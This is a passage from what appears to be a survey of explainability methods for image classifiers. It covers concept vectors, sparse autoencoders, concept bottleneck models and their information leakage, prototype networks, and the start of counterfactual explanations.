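Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In some layers of a standard network, "dotted" scored high for "zebra" but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important. To compare related textures, the user can also train the vector on pictures of stripes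 against pictures of dots and meshes.

Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used networks, red mattered for "fire engine" and arms for "dumbbell", and the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. A sign of more advanced disease scored fairly high for the mild grade, which matched the network's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate.

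Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that TCAV reveals only correlations and cannot establish that a concept drives the decision. Kim and colleagues classify it as a perturbation method. Each description fits part of the procedure. The sensitivity S(x) measures how a small change in the activations affects the network's score, so it does concern how the network computes that score. However, like any gradient, S(x) can be near zero where the score has levelled off, and it does not show whether a larger change would alter the class.

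The vector is only correlated with the word, because the linear classifier uses whatever separates the two sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the ties and suits that CEOs wear. A vector for stripes trained on pictures of striped fabric could also encode fabric.

### Concepts that a program finds

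TCAV can only assess concepts that somebody thinks of testing. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that restriction with ACE, which needs only a trained classifier and some pictures of a class, 50 in the paper's experiments. ACE cuts each picture into 15, then 50, then 80 segments to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups segments whose activations at a late layer are similar. After discarding outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes its TCAV score. The user sees a ranked list of these groups and names each one.

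Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes. For "police van", the tyre and the police logo were important and the asphalt was not. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers looked through 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. A person choosing concepts for TCAV could easily have left jerseys out.

They also scattered patches from a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank canvas. For 20 classes, including "zebra", the network output the right class for more than 80 per cent of these canvases. This intervention on the picture shows that a few textures and parts are enough for the network to identify these classes, without the arrangement that makes them an animal or an object.

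Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to fix several weaknesses of ACE. ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, although a patch can show several properties. It fills the space around a segment with a constant colour, which can distort the activations, and its user has to choose the layer. CRAFT starts from pictures that the network assigned to a class, whether or not the label was right, so its concepts also cover the network's mistakes. It takes random rectangular crops, enlarges them and records their activations, which must not be negative. The activations of n crops form a table A with one row per crop. The program looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to A:

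A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. For example, a layer with three channels might have two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 4) then contains 1 unit of the first concept and 3 units of the second, because 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 4). Since no amount can be negative, a crop's activations are always a sum of parts, and one crop can contain several concepts. For a new picture, the program keeps W fixed and solves only for the amounts.

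Networks tend to merge the concepts of a class in their last layers, because those layers only need to separate classes. If a concept from a late layer looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits it into sub-concepts.

CRAFT then measures importance by intervening on the amounts. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered amounts, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. If M stands for the random multipliers and Y for the output, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

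Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variation in the output that would remain if every multiplier except concept i's were fixed. It includes the effect of concept i in combination with others, which TCAV's derivative along a single vector does not measure. The share has no sign, so a concept that counts against the class can score as high as one that counts for it. The network also receives rebuilt activations, which lack whatever the factorisation failed to capture, so the effects are measured on an approximation of the network's computation.

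To find a concept in a picture, the program applies any ordinary heatmap method to the amount of that concept, as if it were a class score. For the class "chain saw", the user sees the crops that contain the most of each concept, a bar showing each concept's importance, and a separate map per concept for individual pictures. The program doesn't name the concepts. Fel and colleagues interpreted them as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

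### One channel at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation, by Achtibat and colleagues, works with the network's own channels and explains single predictions. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and each unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to it, which is the activation of i times the weight between them. Unit i then receives

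R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same at every step. Ordinary LRP combines the shares of all channels as it works back toward the input, which gives a single heatmap.

Achtibat and colleagues stop the process at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and continue downwards. This produces a map for that channel alone, whose values sum to the channel's contribution to the score. In the zebra example, the heatmap added the channels' contributions together. Methods of this kind keep them separate, giving 2 points for stripes and 2 for the outline in network A, and 0 for stripes and 4 for the outline in network B. A reader who knows what each channel responds to can therefore see that only network A relied on the stripes.

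A user needs example pictures to see what a channel responds to. Researchers had usually chosen the pictures in which the channel was most active, but Achtibat and colleagues choose those in which it was most relevant to a given output, and they mask everything outside the relevant part. The two methods can select different pictures. In their example, four channels all became active on buttons but differed in their relevance to each class. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and a channel for computer keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance to either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard".

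The user sees a ranked set of channels, each with a map on the picture and a row of examples. The ordinary heatmap for the Northern Flicker peaked on the head, but the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the body. Another channel's map marked the red stripe on the head and a red streak in the tail. The examples for this channel were all red, which suggested that colour mattered in the stripe.

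LRP divides a score among channels by a rule, without changing the network, so a channel's large share does not prove that the output would differ without it. Achtibat and colleagues added an intervention in one case, where a standard network had labelled a picture "safe" and the heatmap marked a watermark across the middle. They set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The filters had helped the prediction but were not decisive, so the network must also have used features of the safe.

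They then looked up which other classes relied on one of these filters, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would remove legitimate cues along with the shortcut. Treating single channels as concepts is a general problem because one channel can serve several purposes and one concept can be spread over several channels.

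### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated patterns. A common explanation is that a network needs more features than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, which is that an activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large set nearly at right angles to one another, and that each direction matches a concept a person would recognise.

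A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations in this form. Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on vision transformers, which produce one activation vector x for each patch of a picture. An encoder turns x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W and b terms are learned. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the original space. Training minimises

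‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

so the rebuilt vector should be close to the original while few features are active. The number λ sets the balance between these aims. Their autoencoder for CLIP turned vectors of 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Unlike CRAFT, which extracts a short list of concepts for one class, it learns a single large vocabulary from ImageNet pictures of every class, and nobody has to say in advance which concepts to look for.

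Chiaburu and colleagues point out that training can enforce only part of the assumption. It can require many directions, few active features and directions nearly at right angles, but these conditions do not guarantee that a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Some researchers also argue that certain concepts are not single directions, and propose studying curved surfaces in the space of activations instead. Several later methods replace the simple penalty on the sum of z. In the "TopK" version, for example, the encoder keeps only the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

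To interpret a feature, researchers look at the patches that activate it most. In the tool by Stevens and colleagues, a user selects patches in a picture and sees other pictures in which the same features are strong. They found a feature in CLIP that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. In DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without text, the closest feature also responded to these Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps, so naming it "Brazil" based on the first few pictures would have been wrong.

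### From top pictures to steering

A sparse autoencoder also allows direct tests, because each feature is a direction that researchers can add or remove. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations x into z and note the reconstruction error x − x̂. They change one entry of z, decode the result, add the error back, and pass the new vector to the rest of the model. In one line, with z′ for the changed list,

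x′ = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

If nothing in z changes, x′ equals x, so any change in the output comes from the chosen feature. CRAFT's rebuilt activations do not have this property.

When a classifier on top of CLIP labelled a bird "blue jay", Stevens and colleagues selected patches on its wing and found a feature for which the images that activated it most strongly showed blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in a model that labels each patch of a scene. The model relabelled the sand patches "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

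These interventions establish more than TCAV does because they make a sizeable change and observe a new output, which shows that the output depended on the direction. The claim that the direction stands for blue feathers still rests on the top pictures, although the switch to a bird that lacks blue supports it. Stevens and colleagues present a few chosen examples and acknowledge that finding features worth manipulating still requires manual exploration.

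Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, adds controls to this kind of test. The classifier sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. For each of eight selected features, Sharma blurred the image patch where the feature was strongest and compared the effect with blurring a random patch of the same image. Sharma also zeroed each feature inside the network and compared the effect with zeroing a random feature. Because the network receives the rebuilt activations without the reconstruction error added back, a further control rebuilds them without zeroing any feature.

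The features were often mixed. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, but only on Boeing 737s. It could represent landing gear, the 737, or a combination of the two. Suppressing it would lower the score for "737" in each case, so this test cannot show which interpretation is right.

Sparse autoencoders can also be used on models that do more than classify. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends them to LLaVA, a vision-language model, and examines whether their features can steer the images Stable Diffusion generates.

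### Turning a feature back into a picture

If two properties always occur in the same place, top pictures cannot separate them. A feature that is strong on spotted brown wings might stand for the spots, their density or the brown. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by steering a feature and then converting the altered activations back into an image. They multiply the feature's activation z_k by a factor γ and move the patch's vector h along the feature's direction w_k:

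h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Gu and colleagues weaken or strengthen a feature only in the patches where it is strongest. A separate network, trained to rebuild pictures from the vision model's activations, then generates the same picture with less of the feature and with more of it. In one example, the pictures that activated the feature most showed birds with pale tail feathers, which left open whether the feature stood for the colour, the position of the tail or birds in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail turned whiter.

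In a test of what these steered pictures add, a language model received different kinds of evidence about a feature and had to pick which of two similar new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. On bird photographs, with features from the vision model DINOv3, the language model was right in 66.3 per cent of cases when it saw only the pictures that activated the feature most. Adding the steered pictures raised this to 68.2 per cent, and adding ordinary photographs in which the feature was weak raised it to 73.0 per cent. All three together gave 74.8 per cent. Adding steered pictures to the strong and weak examples improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but usually by less than two percentage points. Most of the gain came from the weak examples, which need no intervention to produce.

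The steering is also imprecise. Features of single patches moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent for features of the summary vector, an extra vector in which a vision transformer gathers information from the whole picture. The drawing network cannot use the summary vector directly, so Gu and colleagues trace each of its features back to the patch features that support it and steer those together. Steering one such feature on photographs of cars made the headlights taller and brighter. These pictures help a person name a feature, but connecting it to a particular classification takes a further step.

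### Name, place and contribution together

Other recent methods give each concept a name, a region and a measure of its effect on the class score, without requiring people to label examples. They take the names from models trained on both pictures and text.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) begins with short descriptions for each class, such as "yellow beak". It uses a segmentation model to find each description in pictures of the class, and keeps the concepts that occur often and cover the object well. *ConEx* then computes a concept vector as the average activation of segments with the concept minus the average activation of segments with other concepts. Elisha and colleagues prefer this to TCAV's linear classifier, which can be sensitive to outliers and to the choice of examples. Combining the vector with the activations of a new picture gives a map of where the concept occurs,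 and multiplying that map by relevance scores from LRP restricts it to places that mattered for the class.

Each concept also gets a weight from an intervention. The program sets the region of the concept to zero, and the weight is the relative fall in the class probability p:

w = (p − p without the region) / p

The user sees one map per concept, each with a name and a weight, and a combined heatmap. The maps for individual pictures are available only for convolutional networks. Zeroing the region of a yellow beak removes its shape along with its colour, so the intervention is better evidence that the location matters than that the colour does. Because the first filter favours concepts that cover the object, it may discard a shortcut in the background, such as snow behind a husky, before the program has measured its effect.

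*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) measures a concept's contribution to the class score inside the network. The method adds a small branch to a trained classifier and trains the branch to reproduce the description that CLIP would compute for the same picture. The concept score is how closely this description matches a phrase such as "striped". Applying Grad-CAM to the concept score instead of the class score maps where the concept is. To measure the concept's contribution, the method takes the 20 channels that matter most for it, replaces their values one by one with the layer's average, and records how far the class score falls.

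Unlike ConEx's, this intervention does not remove everything in a region. But Kuroki and Yamasaki note that channels and concepts do not match one to one, so averaging out the channels for one concept can disturb others. They also compared their regions with areas that people had marked, using their own measure of accuracy on a standard network. CE-FAM averaged 0.361, against 0.334 for an older method that assigns each concept to a single channel. It did much better for whole objects (0.459 against 0.327) but worse for colours (0.294 against 0.393). Heatmaps do not show whether a model used colour, so this weakness matters more than it would seem from the average.

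### Explanations in sentences

Two methods try to tie a text explanation to the classifier by starting from the units that contributed most to its output.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, use LRP to select the ten most relevant units. An existing tool describes each unit in a phrase, based on the pictures that activate it most, and the method records where in the input picture the unit was active. GPT-4 then turns the descriptions and positions into prose. For a "wall clock", the text mentioned clocks and gauges, round objects, and black and white objects, and gave their positions.

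They tested whether the text reflected the classifier by asking people to read an explanation and choose up to five units from a list of described units. Switching off the chosen units changed the predicted class in 66 per cent of cases, against 20 and 19 per cent for two earlier methods that produced text without looking inside the classifier. This tests the units' effect on the prediction directly, but part of the advantage may come from shared wording, since the same tool wrote the phrases used for both the explanation and the list. The result shows that readers could identify influential units from the text, but they could do so even if the phrase for a unit were wrong. The classifier was also weak, with 41.4 per cent accuracy. In a check of the last step, people found invented content in 8 per cent of the texts and omissions in 44 per cent, the omissions partly because the instructions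 asked GPT-4 to summarise.

TEXTER, from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, describes in words the units that matter most to a classifier's decision. It applies Integrated Gradients to the units of a layer instead of the pixels and selects the six with the highest scores. It then optimises an artificial picture to activate those units strongly, translates the classifier's activations for this picture into CLIP's space, and outputs the closest matches among 130 candidate descriptions written by language models. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, TEXTER gave "whisker spots", while an earlier method that translated the activations of the whole photograph gave "cushions".

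The artificial pictures are useful only if they preserve what the classifier responded to. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, assigned the original class to 92 per cent of them. A vision transformer did so for 11 per cent, but for 99 per cent when TEXTER selected features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units. With the autoencoder, ResNet-50's rate fell to 83 per cent. These results support the idea that transformers mix their features more thoroughly than convolutional networks do, and that single units are a poor starting point for explaining transformers.

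The words can still be wrong even when the class stays the same. TEXTER can output only descriptions from its candidate list, which the language models compile from the class name and the photograph, without access to the classifier. If the classifier relied on something nobody would associate with cats, such as a trace of the file format, the list would probably lack the correct description, and TEXTER would still return the closest of the 130 candidates.

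## Models built to decide through named concepts or prototypes

The methods in the previous section explain a trained network without changing it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for building the network so that its decision passes through something a person can read.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they are wrong wherever they differ from the original model. An explanation that never differed would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

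An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't.

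Rudin makes the familiar complaint that heatmaps don't show how the classifier uses the places they mark. In Rudin's illustration, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph of a husky looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Papers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers seldom see this, and a sensible-looking map can lead them to trust a classifier that is always wrong.

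The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves models, such as the linear model that LIME fits to a classifier's scores. A heatmap makes no predictions, and a partial explanation can still be true. "Covering the flank lowers the zebra score by 4 points" is true of all three networks in the earlier zebra example, although it omits everything that distinguishes them. Fine-grained gradient heatmaps often look alike across classes, but Grad-CAM's coarse maps differed between cat and dog. The objection that heatmaps leave out information still holds.

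Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. For example, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such results because a finite data set usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and if those models are numerous and varied, at least one is probably interpretable. Rudin therefore proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but concedes that building one can take more computing and expertise. Whether such a model exists for images has to be tested, and researchers have mostly done so with two designs, concept bottlenecks and prototypes.

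### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, then predicts the label from that list alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build one from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human annotations of its concept. If g maps the picture x to concept scores and f maps those scores to a label, the prediction is f(g(x)).

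Network A from the zebra example would become such a model if training tied its two channels to the concepts "striped" and "horse-like outline". The user could then see that "striped" contributed 2 of the 4 points for "zebra", and could set it to 0 and watch the label change to "horse" without repainting the photograph. Because this changes the score and not the animal, it shows how the model uses its "striped" score but not whether that score measures stripes.

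Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept annotations. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that a finished g produces. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

where a small λ lets the network neglect the concepts in favour of the label.

One task was to grade arthritis on a four-step scale from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The joint model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 of a grade, slightly lower than the standard network's 0.441. The other task was to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network misclassified 17.5 per cent of test pictures, the joint model 19.9 per cent and the independent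 model 24.0 per cent.

Replacing two of the ten predicted signs with the values a radiologist had recorded cut the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated the user making these corrections, so the experiment does not show how well a radiologist would choose and make them at work. The bird results are also optimistic, because the simulated expert never misjudged an attribute.

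The bottleneck also reduced reliance on image backgrounds as a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images and the joint model 48.2 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it. With an error rate of almost half, the joint model may still have relied heavily on backgrounds, and a different set of concepts might not have helped at all.

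### What the concept scores carry

When Koh and colleagues trained the X-ray model jointly with a small λ, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate. The part of the network that computes the grade had evidently learned to use the scores for something other than the named signs.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by reducing the X-ray model's bottleneck to a single concept. They compared it with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the radiologists' true value for that concept. A model that used only the concept should do no better than the oracle. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With the tenth concept alone, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, almost as low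 as with all ten concepts (0.42). The single score must have carried information about the grade that the concept does not contain, which researchers call *information leakage*.

A one-concept bottleneck puts unusually strong pressure on the network to leak. With all ten concepts, the oracle's error was only 0.16, far below the joint model's, so the full model's accuracy doesn't show whether it leaks. Independent training largely avoided leakage in the one-concept test, with errors close to the oracle's, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it might be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended.

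Margeloiu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to map which pixels determined the score for "wing pattern" in the bird models. In both the jointly and the independently trained model, the maps covered the whole bird rather than just the wing. Several heatmap methods also failed to highlight the leg for "leg colour". These are only a few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that heatmaps may be poor tools for this purpose. But the result is plausible because Koh and colleagues had cleaned the bird annotations by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. Any feature that identifies the species therefore also predicts its wing pattern, so a unit named "wing pattern" can predict its concept accurately by responding to the head.

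*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a learned concept score has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does, task information has leaked into the score. Information about other concepts can also leak into it. In a small artificial task, the label was 1 whenever at least one of two concepts was present. When λ was low, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than the concept itself.

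Their medical example shows why this matters to a user. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Joint training rewards the network for encoding any clue to the spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase that clue, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the correction.

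### Closing the leak

A blunt remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept and train the second part of the network on true annotations. Parisini and colleagues note that these "hard" models cannot leak by definition. Hard models lose accuracy when the concepts do not determine the label, and part of the joint bird model's 4-point lead over the independent one may come from leakage. Later designs replaced each score with a vector and often matched the accuracy of standard networks. Parisini and colleagues found that these designs perform well mainly because the vectors carry extra information about the label, and they describe the approach as favouring accuracy over interpretability.

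Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It requires each unit to predict its concept but does not forbid the unit to encode anything else, so in the extreme a unit could encode the entire picture and still satisfy it. They add a penalty that pulls each unit towards a value fixed by its concept alone. For a concept that is either present or absent, the penalty amounts to

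(score − target)², where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

They also add random noise to the scores during training, which makes small differences between two pictures with the same concept value hard to exploit. The fixed targets also make it simpler to correct a concept. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the final layer took raw scores as input, which have no natural value for "present", so the program corrected a concept by inserting the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. With the new penalty, it inserts −3 or 3.

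The penalty limits what information a score can carry, but does not determine which part of the image the score is based on. A unit could output exactly 3 for every bird with striped wings and still take its evidence from the beak. The penalty also cannot supply a missing concept. If the concepts do not determine the label, a model that stops leaking loses the accuracy that leakage provided.

Bottleneck models also need concept annotations for training. Nguyen and colleagues describe variants that avoid much of this work. One uses CLIP to score each picture against a written list of concepts, and another builds the bottleneck on the features of an existing network to preserve its accuracy. The scores in the first variant depend on how well CLIP recognises the concepts, which is another reason a score may not match the concept it is named after.

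### Prototype networks

A prototype network decides by resemblance to training pictures and needs no list of concepts. ProtoPNet, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, is the model that Rudin, one of its co-authors, offered as evidence that image classifiers can be interpretable. It starts with ordinary convolutional layers, which turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of activations. The network also learns ten prototypes for each class, and each prototype is a list of the same length. If d is the distance between a cell's list and a prototype, their similarity is

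log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. For each prototype the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results to get the class score.

Training draws the cells of each picture towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. The program then replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same class, so it can show the user a real image patch for each one. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the user sees that the head resembles a training bird's head (similarity 6.499) and the wing resembles another bird's wing (4.392). These similarities enter the sum that decides the label, whereas a post-hoc method would estimate them after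 the decision.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and tested them on bird photographs cropped to the bird. Their accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the corresponding standard network to 3.5 points below it. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to that of the best networks of the time.

### Similar to whom?

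The explanation works only if patches that are close in the network's activations also look alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this in both directions. One experiment altered some pixels in pictures of correctly classified birds so that a prototype would match the wrong place. The changes were at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, too small for people to see. In one case the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. The network still labelled the altered pictures correctly. Deliberate noise of this kind can mislead most neural networks, so the result shows that absurd matches are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

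In the other experiment, which is closer to ordinary practice, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as could happen when training data come from different sources. The network found strong, sensible-looking matches on compressed test pictures of these species, but similarity scores and accuracy fell sharply on the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person. The network had relied on traces of compression, much as the marketplace's image detector had relied on the file format, but its explanation only showed one bird's head next to another. Adversarial training and data augmentation made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

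Even a model designed to show what it detects in an image can end up showing only where it detects it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in ProtoPNet. When the network matches the head of a white pelican to a prototype of another pelican's head, the match could rest on the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

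Nauta and colleagues added a way to find out. Their program makes five altered copies of a picture, changing the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. It bends shapes by shifting pixels along a wave, for instance, and removes fine texture with a noise filter. The importance of a property is the fall in similarity:

importance = similarity of the original − similarity of the altered copy

For the pelican, hue and beak shape mattered. Another prototype, from the green spotted catbird, matched a patch of a different colour on another species. The scores attributed this match to texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all to hue, so a person who saw only the two patches might well have misjudged why they matched. The alterations are not perfectly separate, since a wave that bends the beak also bends any pattern on it. The scores also come from a post-hoc method, which the model was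 supposed to make unnecessary.

### The price in accuracy

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, provide recent figures for the cost of prototypes. They begin by arguing that many standard convolutional networks already have the form of a prototype model. Such a network averages the activations of all R cells and compares the average with a list of weights c for each class. Averaging first or last makes no difference, so

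class score = (1/R) × Σᵣ (activations of cell r · c)

The network thus compares every cell with one "prototype" per class, the weight list c. But these lists are poor prototypes because they mark which side of a boundary a class lies on and can be far from any actual picture of the class.

Their remedy keeps the trained layers and replaces only the final classifier. K-means, a clustering algorithm, groups the training pictures of each class, and the centres of the groups become the prototypes. The simplest version, proposed by earlier researchers, outputs the class of the prototype nearest to the averaged activations. Other versions match each cell to its nearest prototype and classify the picture by a vote over the cells, which also produces a map of the picture. All the models compared use ResNet-34, a standard network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs,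 on everyday objects and animals (STL10) and on the 200 bird species.

| Model | STL10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Prototypes for whole pictures | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Prototypes for cells, last block of layers | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Prototypes for cells, last three blocks | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.7 | 66.4 |

On the bird images, models with more detailed explanations lost more accuracy, from half a point for whole-picture prototypes to 26 points for the finest maps. ProtoPNet lost 12.7 points, far more than the 3.5 that Chen and colleagues had reported as their worst case. Rudin had acknowledged that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and Boubekki and Clemmensen were testing a competitor to their own method, so a carefully tuned ProtoPNet may do better. Still, the result weakens the hope that image models can be made interpretable without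 losing accuracy. The smallest loss in the table came from whole-picture prototypes, which don't single out a part or a property.

### Explanations that run alongside the decision

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) warn in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that a network may compute its explanation and its prediction in one shared process without using the explanation to make the prediction. Such a "parallel rationalization" has the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation. In other designs, the explanation comes first, but so much computation separates it from the output that nobody can tell what it contributed. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore require the model to compute the explanation before the prediction, derive the prediction from it in one simple step, and express the explanation in features with unambiguous meanings.

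Concept bottlenecks with a linear final layer meet the first two conditions but fail the third when leakage occurs. ProtoPNet also meets the first two but not the third, because its similarity scores determine the label but the patches it displays do not show exactly what those scores measure.

A model can also contain both kinds of explanation at once. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) recognises facial expressions through a concept bottleneck and then draws a sketch to explain the result. It adjusts the pen strokes until CLIP's embedding of the sketch is close to its embeddings of the photograph and the predicted label. Because the label is an input to the drawing, the sketch cannot have influenced the prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch rationalises the prediction through extra pathways outside the original model, but a user who sees only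 the finished drawing cannot tell.

Lobet and Chiaromonte's own design, PiNet, meets the conditions by having a deep network compute a separate weight for every feature of each input:

prediction = a + Σ (weight of feature × value of feature)

On images, the features can be the pixels themselves. The weights then determine the prediction by construction, and in Lobet and Chiaromonte's tests the resulting maps identified relevant pixels about as well as Grad-CAM did, with no loss of predictive accuracy. But a set of pixel weights is a heatmap, which shows exactly how much each pixel of the flank added to the zebra score but not why the deep network chose those weights. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise a related risk, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. Because the network computes the weights from the whole picture, they can fall on the cat even if the network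 used the box to compute them.

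## Changing the image to see what changes the decision

To test whether Lobet and Chiaromonte's network relied on the litter box, one can paint the box out of the photograph and run the network again. Counterfactual methods automate this kind of test by editing a photograph until the classifier outputs a different class. The difference between the two pictures is the explanation. An edit can change a colour or texture as well as remove an object, so it can show what the classifier responded to, not only where.

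### What the program searches for

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, give the usual form of the search. Let f be the classifier, x the original picture and y the class the user asks about. The counterfactual image is the picture x′ that minimises

λ₁ × L(f(x′), y) + λ₂ × d(x′, x)

Here L is large when the classifier's output for x′ is far from y, d measures how much x′ differs from x, and the two λs set the balance.

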